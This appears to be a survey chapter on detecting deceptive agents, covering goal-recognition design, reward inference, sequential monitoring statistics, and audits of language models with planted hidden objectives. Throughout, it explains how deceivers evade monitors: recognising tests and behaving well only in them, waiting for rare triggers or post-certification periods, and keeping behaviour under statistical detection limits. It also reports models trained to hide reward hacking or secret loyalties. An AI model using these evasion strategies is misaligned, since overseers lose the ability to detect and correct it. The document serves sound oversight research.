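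### Designs for people who take odd routes

An allowance limits how far people stray from the best route, but says nothing about the direction in which they tend to stray. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, replace it with a model of how the agent actually behaves. Their method has three stages:

1. Generate many random environments (150,000 in one case) and calculate the WCD of each for the modelled agent.
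2. Train a neural network to predict the WCD directly from the layout.
3. Change the layout one element at a time, each time choosing the valid change that the network's gradient favours most, with a penalty for the cost of changes.

On 6 by 6 grids with efficient agents, the new method reduced the WCD about as much as an exhaustive search, in 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13 by 13 grids, exact methods did not finish a single layout within an hour, and the new method did better than greedy searches, which take the best single change at each step. It also worked when the designer could open blocked cells, and in a cooking game where the goal was a recipe and the designer could move the ingredients and equipment.

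Kasumba and colleagues recruited 200 online workers to walk through 6 by 6 grids and trained a network on their moves. The network predicted new participants' next moves 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that assumed people take the shortest route. They then recruited another 200 workers to test 30 grids, each in an original version and three redesigned ones. People with different goals shared the fewest moves in the grids redesigned using the network, and a program that inferred goals from early moves was most accurate in those grids.

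This is good evidence that a designer should study real behaviour. But the "worst case" is the worst case only for the person being modelled. The model is 84% accurate per move, so if its errors are independent, it would predict ten moves in a row correctly less than a fifth of the time. The participants also had no reason to hide where they were going. The method assumes that their behaviour stays the same after the redesign, but a deceiver who learned why the walls had moved would have good reason to change it.

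### Choosing where to look

In *active goal recognition*, the observer chooses what to do while the agent is acting, whereas a redesign is fixed before the agent arrives. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of an attacker trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police have fixed cameras and a drone but only enough officers for one roadblock, so they need to know the escape route first.

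Their method relies on *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. The convoy has to pass the branch on the north road to reach the airport, so being at the branch is a landmark for the airport. It isn't one for the port, which the convoy can reach from the south. The observer repeats these steps:

1. List the landmarks of each remaining goal.
2. Keep the landmarks that the fewest goals share, since finding one of these eliminates the most alternatives.
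3. Use a planning program to find actions that test one of them, such as flying the drone to the branch and looking.
4. Carry out the plan and add the result to the record.
5. Run an ordinary goal-recognition program on the longer record and drop the goals that no longer fit.

Shvo and McIlraith compared active and passive observers in seven domains with 15 problems each. They measured how much of the agent's behaviour was still to come when the observer settled on the right goal. The active observer did better in every domain. The gain was smallest in the city escape, from 85% to 90%, and largest in one of the domains with warehouse logs to inspect, from 44% to 66%. In the grid domain, after a fifth of the observations, the active observer had 10% of the wrong goals left to eliminate, compared with 80% for the passive one.

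All the agents in these tests followed optimal plans, and the researchers did not count the time the observer would need to carry out its own plans. For example, a drone that takes fifteen minutes to reach the branch may arrive after the convoy has left.

The same work distinguishes two ways to eliminate a goal, and the difference matters when the agent may be deceptive. A test *refutes* a goal if no plan for that goal, even a wasteful one, fits the result. A weaker test only fails to *confirm* the goal, meaning that no optimal plan fits. If the drone sees the convoy at the branch, the port is unconfirmed, since no efficient driver would go that way to the port. But a convoy bound for the port could also go there as a feint. If the drone instead watches the branch until the convoy could no longer reach the airport by its deadline, and the convoy never passes, the airport is refuted whatever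 the driver intended, because the branch is a landmark that every route to the airport must pass.

Missing sightings deserve as much attention as sightings. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* describes an observer that moves around a grid with a limited field of view and keeps a joint probability for the agent's position and goal. Looking at a place and finding it empty lowers the probability of every goal that should have brought the agent there. Of two inference methods given the same sequence of sightings and empty views, the one that used the empty views did better in every condition.

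That observer scores its beliefs by squaring the probability of each goal and adding the squares. The score is 1 when it is certain and 1/3 when three goals are equally likely. Before moving, it estimates the score that each option would lead to on average. The same calculation can place a single camera for the convoy, with all three destinations equally likely at the start:

| Camera position | Convoy reaches it after | Expected score, honest convoys | Expected score, half of port convoys feint north |
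|---|---|---|---|
| Road out of the depot | 0 min | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| North road, just past the fork | 10 min | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| North road, just past the branch | 25 min | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first camera records every convoy but doesn't help distinguish their destinations. If no convoys feint, the second camera is clearly the best because it gives the same information as the third 15 minutes earlier. If port convoys feint as far as the branch, the observer has to choose between an earlier answer and a more informative one.

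The hardest experiment used a 20 by 20 grid, with the agent starting out of sight. An observer that moved at random and ignored blanks ended up giving the real goal a probability above 50% in 12% of cases. One that used blanks and headed for the agent's most likely position did so in 60%. A more elaborate observer that planned ahead to find informative moves did so in only 30%, probably because it could plan only about four moves ahead. The study assumes that the agent is unaware of the observer, so the agent never tried to stay out of view.

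### Choosing tasks to measure a reward

An observer estimating a reward function can choose which environments to test the agent in. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if the observer knows how the agent makes decisions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer pick the environments. They distinguish ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the scale of the rewards, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has tried too few environments. If the observer can set the effects of every action, the number of experiments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision it wants.

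A simple example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a haulage firm values a trip to the port more than a trip to the hospital, by an unknown amount between 0 and 16. The observer offers a bonus of 8 for going to the hospital. If the firm still goes to the port, the difference is more than 8, and the next offer is 12. If it goes to the hospital, the difference is less than 8, and the next offer is 4. Each choice halves the range, so four offers narrow it to a width of 1 and ten narrow it to about 0.016. The bonus also lets the observer measure the difference in known units, which watching alone would not.

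Observers can rarely set conditions freely. Amin and Singh show that when an observer has a fixed list of possible environments, choosing the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible sequence. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward function stays the same throughout, and each task adds known rewards. Whenever the learner's choice falls too far short, the person demonstrates a better one. If somebody else picks the tasks, the learner can still limit how often this happens, but it may never learn about preferences that those tasks don't involve.

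These guarantees assume that the agent acts optimally in every task and has the same reward function throughout. One lie can invalidate them. Suppose the real difference is 5, but the firm turns down the first offer of 8, giving up a gain of 3. The observer now believes the difference is between 8 and 16. If the firm is honest from then on, it accepts 12, 10 and 9, and the observer concludes the difference is between 8 and 9. Every later answer fits this conclusion, because the observer never returns to the range it has excluded.

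One clue is that the estimate has settled at the boundary set by the first answer. A careful observer would repeat the first offer. The firm can refuse again, but it loses another 3 each time it refuses.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell a test from ordinary conditions can behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards. Suppose that 20% of agents are deceivers, honest agents always pass a test, and deceivers pass only if they recognise it. If they recognise it with probability r, the probability that an agent that has passed is a deceiver is

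0.2·r / (0.2·r + 0.8).

This probability is 11% if r is one half, 18% if r is 0.9, and still 20% if deceivers always recognise the test. The last case is pooling again, because deceivers who recognise the test behave like everyone else.

Whether repeated testing helps depends on why deceivers recognise the tests. If deceivers have an independent 10% chance of missing the signs in each of ten tests, an agent that passes all ten has an 8% probability of being a deceiver. But if nine in ten deceivers know a sign that all the tests share, and the rest never notice it, the probability stays at 18% however many tests the agent passes. The observer usually can't tell from the results which case applies. Researchers have measured how well language models recognise tests.

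An agent may also exploit the observer's power to intervene. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that choose routes from which the observer learns little, so that the observer blocks the wrong roads.

Even an undetected test has drawbacks. Amato and Baisero (2019) point out in *Active Goal Recognition* that moving a camera or a robot takes time from the observer's other work. Tests can also burden honest agents. If one convoy in a thousand is deceptive, a road closure that delays each convoy by ten minutes adds about 167 hours of driving for every deceptive convoy it affects.

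A test can also change the goal it was meant to reveal. A firm that accepts a bonus for hospital trips may buy refrigerated lorries for them and still prefer the hospital after the bonus ends. In an extreme case, Shvo and McIlraith let their observer interfere freely, and it "eliminated" goals by making them impossible, which in the grid could mean changing locks or stealing keys. They normally prevent this by forbidding any observer action that affects a landmark, though they accept that placing an obstacle and watching the agent's next move can be useful. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) lets the observer plan such interventions while the agent is on its way.

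Finally, a test separates two reward functions only if they lead to different behaviour in it. If the observer wants to know whether the port is worth 6 or 10 more than the hospital, bonuses of 5 and 11 are both useless, because the firm would refuse the first and accept the second whichever value is correct. If a goal affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, those circumstances may be hard to stage or too dangerous to create on purpose.

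### Tests that look ordinary, and feints that cost more

The most direct way to stop tests from being recognised is to make them resemble ordinary conditions. An observer can use real roadworks instead of staging a closure, or vary the tests so that they share no telltale sign. The observer can also make ordinary conditions look more like tests, for instance by leaving cameras at every junction whether or not anyone is watching.

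Suppose a deceiver can't tell tests from real opportunities. It gains 1 by taking a real opportunity and loses 9 if it takes the bait in a test. If a share p of apparent opportunities are tests, taking one is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p)·1 > p·9,

that is, when p is below 10%. Below that share, the deceiver takes its chances and the observer eventually catches it in a test. Above it, the deceiver behaves honestly everywhere. The observer then gets good behaviour without finding out who would misbehave if the tests stopped. Somebody who wants to identify deceivers should therefore test less often than somebody who only wants to deter them.

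The observer's other option is to make it harder to act like an agent with a different goal. Suppose guards leave for the airport only when a convoy reaches the branch, and a port convoy would accept a delay of up to 25 minutes to mislead them. With the coast road open, the feint adds 20 minutes, so it is worthwhile. Closing the road raises the delay to 30 minutes, so port convoys do better to go south. A convoy at the branch is then almost certainly going to the airport.

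The closure works only because the guards wait until the branch. If they left as soon as a convoy turned north, a port convoy could turn round a minute after the fork and lose only two minutes. If misleading the guards were worth an hour's delay, port convoys would still drive to the branch and back, and the observer would learn only that they value the deception at thirty minutes or more.

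## How many observations a monitor needs

Even when honest and deceptive agents behave differently, an observer may need many observations to distinguish the difference from chance. The number depends on how much the two kinds of behaviour differ and how often the observer is willing to be wrong.

A *monitor*, an observer with a duty to raise an alarm, can treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the agent follows an honest *reference policy*, or it follows some other policy. A *false alarm* means accusing an honest agent, and a *miss* means clearing a deceptive one. To compare the hypotheses, the monitor calculates the *likelihood ratio*:

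L = P(record | other policy) / P(record | reference policy).

Suppose a convoy delivers to the port every day. An honest convoy takes the north road on 20% of days, when traffic is heavy in the south, and a deceptive one takes it on 60%. Each trip on the north road then multiplies L by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each trip on the south road multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

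Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that has no fixed length. The monitor chooses a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m that it can accept. It starts with L at 1, updates L after each observation, and follows three rules:

- raise the alarm if L is at least (1 − m)/a;
- clear the agent if L is at most m/(1 − a);
- otherwise keep watching.

With a at 5% and m at 10%, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. They give slightly different error rates from the ones chosen, because L usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. One run might go like this:

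| Trip | Road | L after the trip | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 3 | Keep watching |
| 2 | South | 1.5 | Keep watching |
| 3 | North | 4.5 | Keep watching |
| 4 | North | 13.5 | Keep watching |
| 5 | South | 6.75 | Keep watching |
| 6 | North | 20.25 | Raise the alarm |

If the convoy had gone south on its first four trips, L would have fallen to 0.0625 and the monitor would have cleared it.

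For this convoy, the test takes between seven and eight trips on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A fixed-length test needs 13 trips to meet the same targets. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to AI agents because each trial costs money.

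The monitor can also check L after every trip, because if the agent is honest, the probability that L ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor watches. A monitor that instead ran a standard 5% test after each trip, and stopped at the first positive result, would eventually accuse almost every honest agent.

The monitor can fail if it assumes the wrong alternative. If the deceptive convoy goes north on 35% of days rather than the assumed 60%, L tends to fall over time and the monitor will probably clear it. L tends to fall at any rate below the break-even point of about 39%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves an equivalent result for a test that issues safety certificates. Given unlimited time, the test certifies any system whose rate of unsafe events stays below a break-even point, even if that rate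 is well above the reference rate.

Some tests don't require a specific alternative hypothesis. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes one that compares distributions of behaviour scores and reports a change only if the difference exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. The test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate and, under certain assumptions, will eventually detect any larger change, though this could take many observations.

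### A limit on every test

How fast L moves depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies, the measure that earlier compared an observer's model of an agent with the agent's real policy. If P gives the probability of each observation x under the reference policy and Q gives it under the alternative, then

KL = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

For the convoy, this is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33. An honest trip lowers the logarithm of L by that amount on average.

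KL divergence also limits what any test can achieve. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, asked how much a sender can transmit by radio before a warden notices. They rely on three standard facts:

1. For the best possible test, the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate equals 1 minus the *total variation distance*. To get this distance, add up the differences between the two probabilities of every possible record, ignoring signs, and halve the total.
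2. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), a result called Pinsker's inequality.
3. Over n independent observations, the total KL divergence is n times the divergence for one.

Together these give

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(n·KL/2).

A monitor that ignored the evidence and tossed a coin would have a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1. If the monitor sees only one trip, its best rule is to raise the alarm if the convoy goes north. This rule has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40%, which add up to 0.6, just above the formula's minimum of 0.59.

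Subtler deception takes far longer to detect. If the divergence between honest and deceptive behaviour is 0.001 per independent episode, the false-alarm and miss rates still add up to at least 0.78 after 100 episodes, so even the best test does little better than a coin flip. To bring that sum down to 0.1, the monitor needs at least 1,620 episodes.

That many observations are necessary but may not be enough. Suppose an honest convoy goes north on 50% of trips and a deceptive one on 52.2%, which gives a divergence of 0.001. After 1,620 trips, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates still add up to about 0.37. Reducing that sum to 0.1 takes about 5,400 trips.

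The minimum number of episodes is inversely proportional to the divergence. If changing the conditions makes the divergence ten times larger, the monitor needs at least 162 episodes instead of 1,620. If agents with different goals behave identically, the divergence is zero and the sum of the monitor's error rates stays at 1, however many episodes it observes. In research on deception under supervision, *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) uses the same divergence to measure how far an agent departs from its instructions, and *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) uses it to set a minimum for the sum of the supervisor's error rates.

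The longer a monitor observes, the more deception can go undetected in total, but the less often it can occur. Bash and colleagues found that the information a sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of times it uses the channel. Similarly, if an honest convoy goes north half of the time, a deceptive one can add about two northward trips in 100, or about 22 in 10,000, and keep the sum of the monitor's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities at 0.78 or more.

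Ruling out a small difference therefore takes many runs. Singh considers a simulated robot task in which 45% of ordinary runs involve commands that bring the robots too close together. To rule out a rate one percentage point higher, an assessor needs at least 22,942 runs on average if the assessor must pass 95% of systems at the 45% rate and no more than 0.625% at the higher rate. Singh's assessment allowed 40 runs. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

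All these figures assume independent episodes. Singh warns that separate video frames or correlated actions don't count as extra trials. If traffic determines the convoy's road for a week at a time, seven daily trips in that week provide no more evidence than one, and the minimum of 1,620 episodes becomes 1,620 weeks.

### Misbehaviour that is rare

Some actions are conclusive the first time they happen, because no honest agent would take them. The monitor then only has to wait for one, but the wait may be long. If a deceptive agent misbehaves in one episode in 1,000, independently each time, it has a clean record after 1,000 episodes with probability

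0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, a monitor needs to observe about 3,000 episodes. For other rates of misbehaviour, the number of episodes needed for the same chance is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

The KL divergence between this agent and an honest one is about 0.001 per episode, as it is for the convoy that goes north slightly too often. But the sum of the error rates falls to 0.1 after about 2,300 episodes for this agent, compared with 5,400 for the convoy. The divergence gives a minimum number of episodes, and the actual number depends on how the agent's behaviour differs from honest behaviour.

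Even 3,000 clean episodes may not be reassuring for a heavily used system. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 episodes has a 74% chance of passing a 3,000-episode test, and would then misbehave about 1,000 times in ten million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures without running millions of tests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method should work only if the later queries resemble the tested ones.

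### When the agent chooses its moment

The calculation also requires an assumed rate of misbehaviour, and the conclusion can depend almost entirely on it. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes every test, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if the company had assumed a rate of 0.01%, the probability would fall only to 47.5%.

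If a misaligned assistant always recognises tests and behaves well in them, neither rate applies, and L stays at 1 no matter how many tests it passes.

Singh shows that this problem remains even if the agent behaves perfectly normally throughout the assessment. Suppose that passing earns a system a permanent certificate and H further episodes with nobody checking. If a fraction c of ordinary systems pass, and interference after the certificate raises the rate of unsafe events from p to v, the expected number of extra events is

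H·(v − p)·c.

With 1,000 unchecked episodes, a rise from 1% to 21%, and 95% of ordinary systems passing, this comes to 190. No statistical test can reduce it without passing fewer ordinary systems, because the data from the assessment contain nothing unusual. But the monitor can keep watching and can permanently withdraw the certificate. Singh describes such a monitor, under which the number of unsafe events above a reference rate grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes.

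An agent can escape detection without recognising a test or waiting for a certificate if the situations that trigger its misbehaviour are rare in testing and common in use. Suppose a trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in one real task in ten. A set of 1,000 tests then has a 90% chance of not including it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, when triggers are this rare in tests, no method that sees only inputs and outputs can estimate the risk reliably, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results. The proof does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings.

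### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is deceptive. A monitor detects 90% of the deceptive agents and raises false alarms about 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. People who see the 90% and overlook how rare deceivers are commit the *base-rate fallacy*. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable here, since only about one cleared agent in 10,000 is deceptive, but that is mostly because deceivers are rare to begin with.

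Catching more deceivers would hardly make the monitor's alarms more reliable. Even if it caught every deceiver, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it instead falsely flagged only 0.1% of honest agents, 47% of its alarms would be correct.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) found the same pattern in computer security. In one example, a small network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a monitor flags all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms are false. If it flags one in 1,000 of the others, about 98% are false. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators lose faith in an alarm well before that point, perhaps when half of its warnings are false.

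The same arithmetic applies to AI auditing. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 1% of research projects had been sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the alarms raised by the study's human auditors would be correct.

Base rates also affect how to interpret the result of Wald's test. The odds that an agent is deceptive after the test are the odds beforehand multiplied by L. If one convoy in 1,000 is deceptive, then after the alarm at six trips, with L at 20.25, the chance that this convoy is deceptive is still only 2%. L must reach 999 before deception is as likely as honesty. For a convoy that really goes north on 60% of days, L would reach 999 in about 19 trips on average, so waiting is worthwhile if the monitor can tolerate the delay.

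### What a second test adds

A second test with the same error rates can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.9/0.01 = 90, so two alarms raise the probability of deception from 0.1% to 89%. Requiring both alarms reduces the share of deceivers caught from 90% to 81% but cuts the number of false alarms among 100,000 agents from 999 to about 10.

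Independence here means that, among honest agents, those that trigger one test are no more likely than others to trigger the other, and the same is true among deceptive agents. Tests of the same behaviour rarely meet this condition. For example, one detour may cause both a low rationality measure and a camera's report of a convoy on the coast road, so an honest convoy avoiding the bridge sets off both alarms. Suppose that, among agents that trigger one test, 50% of the honest ones and 95% of the deceptive ones also trigger the other. The probability of deception after two alarms is then only 15%.

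Different auditors can also miss the same flaws. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, a researcher introduced 33 flaws into AI safety experiments, and three to six people audited each affected record. Individual auditors missed a flaw 74% of the time. If their misses had been independent, about a quarter of the flaws would have gone unnoticed by everyone, but 16 of the 33 did. This is probably because some flaws are hard to see for anyone reading the same record.

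A better second test uses a different source of evidence. The monitor could check whether the convoy still goes north when the drivers have no reason to think they are being watched, or compare its route with what their employer asked for. A deceiver that has prepared for both tests may still pass them.

### What a detection claim has to state

Anyone who claims to have detected deception, or to have found none, should state:

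- *The reference policy*, and the evidence for it. If the figure of 20% comes from summer traffic, winter traffic may cause extra alarms.
- *The alternatives tested*, with the tasks and conditions that the data cover. A test for convoys that go north on 60% of days can clear one that goes north on 35%.
- *The threshold*, and whether the monitor set it before seeing the data. A threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any record look suspicious or innocent.
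- *Both error rates*, with the number of independent observations behind them and the unit they refer to. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. A rate of 1% per step would become 63% over 100 independent steps.
- *Whether the agent could adapt*. It matters whether the agent knew about the monitor, could tell which episodes counted, or could act after the monitor stopped watching.

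The monitor could properly claim that the six trips are about 20 times as probable if the convoy goes north on 60% of days as if it goes north on 20%. The monitor set its thresholds in advance for about 5% false alarms and 10% misses, and treated the trips as independent. The 10% miss rate does not apply if the convoy knew which six trips the monitor would count.

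## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

An auditor who examines a language model for hidden aims has no list of possible aims to start from. The model might favour one country's interests, flatter its users or write code that only appears to work, and the auditor has to think of each possibility before testing it. The model's actions are pieces of text, which are too numerous to list, and it is rarely obvious how much effort each one takes. But the auditor can do things that the convoy's observer could not, such as asking the same question thousands of times or comparing the model with an earlier version. Some auditors can also examine the model's training data, its internal activity, or the reasoning it writes before it answers.

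### Rewards inferred from text

Bou and colleagues apply IRL to a language model by treating each prompt as a state and each complete answer as a single action that ends the episode. This removes much of the usual ambiguity of rewards, because an observer doesn't have to separate the reward for an answer from the value of what follows it. It also excludes any objective that depends on what happens after the answer, such as gaining a user's trust over several conversations.

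As described earlier, they compare a language model with a copy trained to be less toxic. The score of a toxicity classifier served as the reward in that training, and both models wrote short continuations of the same prompts. The comparison has four steps:

1. Convert each continuation into a list of numerical features, taken from the model's own internal representation of the text.
2. Find the range of feature weights under which the copy's text tends to get a higher reward than the original's.
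3. Repeat this with new data for five rounds, using each round's result as the prior for the next.
4. Train the original model on the inferred reward and check whether it comes to behave like the copy.

In step 2, if R is the inferred reward and α is a fixed number, the probability that the copy's text counts as the better one is

1 / (1 + exp(−α·(R(copy's text) − R(original's text)))).

The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from a public collection of about 99,000. The average inferred rewards for toxic and non-toxic text were 1.8 standard deviations apart with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.3 with a 1-billion-parameter model. On a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer about 73% of the time with either model.

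The last step, training a model on the inferred reward, is the most demanding test. A model trained on the reward inferred after one round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself and losing the topic. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward.

There is weaker evidence that the method's uncertainty estimates show when the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data, but a high correlation follows almost automatically from how the method calculates uncertainty. The reward is a weighted sum of features φ_i, measured from their average, and each weight has its own variance σ_i². The variance of the reward is therefore Σ σ_i²·φ_i², which tends to be larger for texts further from the average, even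 if the inferred reward is wrong.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a more flexible reward. They assume that training changes a model's probabilities according to

P_trained(answer) = P_original(answer)·exp(R/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt and β here sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If training raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 30%, the reward for that answer is β·ln 3, or about 1.1β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

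The method doesn't require these probabilities. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the original. It then trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from each set of five, and uses the network's score for an answer as the reward. The constant cancels because all five answers are to the same prompt.

Next, a *sparse autoencoder* divides the network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each score then becomes a sum of the features' separate contributions. The auditor supplies examples of *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage, and suspects the features that add unusually large amounts to the scores of these examples.

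Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B using five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in the abstract is the best case. In 84% to 88% of answer pairs, both rewards scored the same answer higher. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. A judge preferred the new models' answers to those of the originally trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

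The suspect features also helped to identify hacked answers. They achieved an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and for the original reward score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In models that had learned to write long answers, the features corresponded to habits such as restating a point and adding unnecessary caveats.

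Neither study recovered a reward that a model was hiding. The researchers chose the rewards, and the models followed them openly. Padding an answer is closer to a hidden objective, because nobody asked for it, but the models did nothing to conceal it. Beigi and colleagues also needed about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, which they acknowledge limits the method when nobody has anticipated the problem.

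Both methods explain only the difference between two versions of a model. If the original already had a hidden aim and training did not change it, the comparison would not show it. The comparison would also miss an aim that affects answers only to certain prompts, unless the auditor happened to include those prompts.

### Objectives planted for auditors to find

To test whether auditors can detect a model's hidden objective, researchers train a model to have one and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

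Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached.

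The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it, a technique adapted from Marks and colleagues. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. One version of this training only showed the model answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a harsher version also penalised answers that did. Using every combination of planting method and further training for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

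The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each model with each set of tools:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
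| Many openings that the model's answer had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated program that tests models in risky scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote the texts, prompts or openings. When the investigator wrote them itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

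Making the model write the user's messages exposed a behaviour that is hard to find by asking. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator would rarely think of claiming to work there, but when these models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim and saw the feedback change. This approach succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training against confessions.

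Some evidence was useless to an investigator that had not thought of the right explanation, which can happen when an auditor has no list of candidate goals. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries of test conversations described a model's steadily rising enthusiasm, and the investigator mistook it for flattery.

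The standard for success is also lenient, because a run can include nine wrong guesses and still count as successful. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew there was one to find, so the results can't show how often it would report one in a model that had none. An auditor would need that false positive rate to judge how many alarms are false when hidden objectives are rare.

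A planted objective can be much harder to find if it is narrow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examined models trained to serve the interests of a particular party, the principal, under certain conditions. Five techniques that relied on the models' answers never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activates it. Only auditors who also knew the principal had any chance of detecting it. Longer conversations run by Petri did no better, because the loyal behaviour never appeared in them.

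Each rate comes from 30 answers per technique and model. A technique that worked 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of failing in all 30 attempts, so a technique that scored zero probably has a low success rate, but a rate of 1% or 2% would be easy to miss.

### Traces in ordinary answers

The absence of bad behaviour doesn't mean that a model's answers are identical to an honest model's. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looks for small differences with a *base model*, a language model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. The method works as follows:

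1. Collect ordinary answers from the model under audit.
2. Write a short description of an assistant for each hypothesis, for example one that secretly wants to harm the user.
3. Put each description above the user's question, and have the base model calculate how probable the audited model's answer would be as the next piece of text.
4. Subtract the logarithms of the probabilities under two descriptions, and add up the differences over many answers.

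The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test. In one example, a user asks what to do about a group member who did very little work. A model that secretly wants to harm the user suggests talking to that person privately. Its answer scores +0.7 on the comparison between harm and friendship, which means it is about twice as probable under the harmful description as under the friendly one. A model that secretly wants to become the user's friend suggests talking to the whole team. Its answer scores −1.4, which means it is about four times as probable under the friendly description. Amram could not see any secret intention in either answer.

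In the main test, a model with 7 billion parameters received a hidden instruction to want to harm the user but to behave well because it had no opportunity to do harm. It answered 300 everyday dilemmas several times, and Amram removed any answer that gave the instruction away. Given 30 answers at a time, the base model distinguished this model from one without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, which saw both candidate instructions and the answers, scored 0.48. The model that wrote the answers scored 0.36 when asked to classify them, worse than chance.

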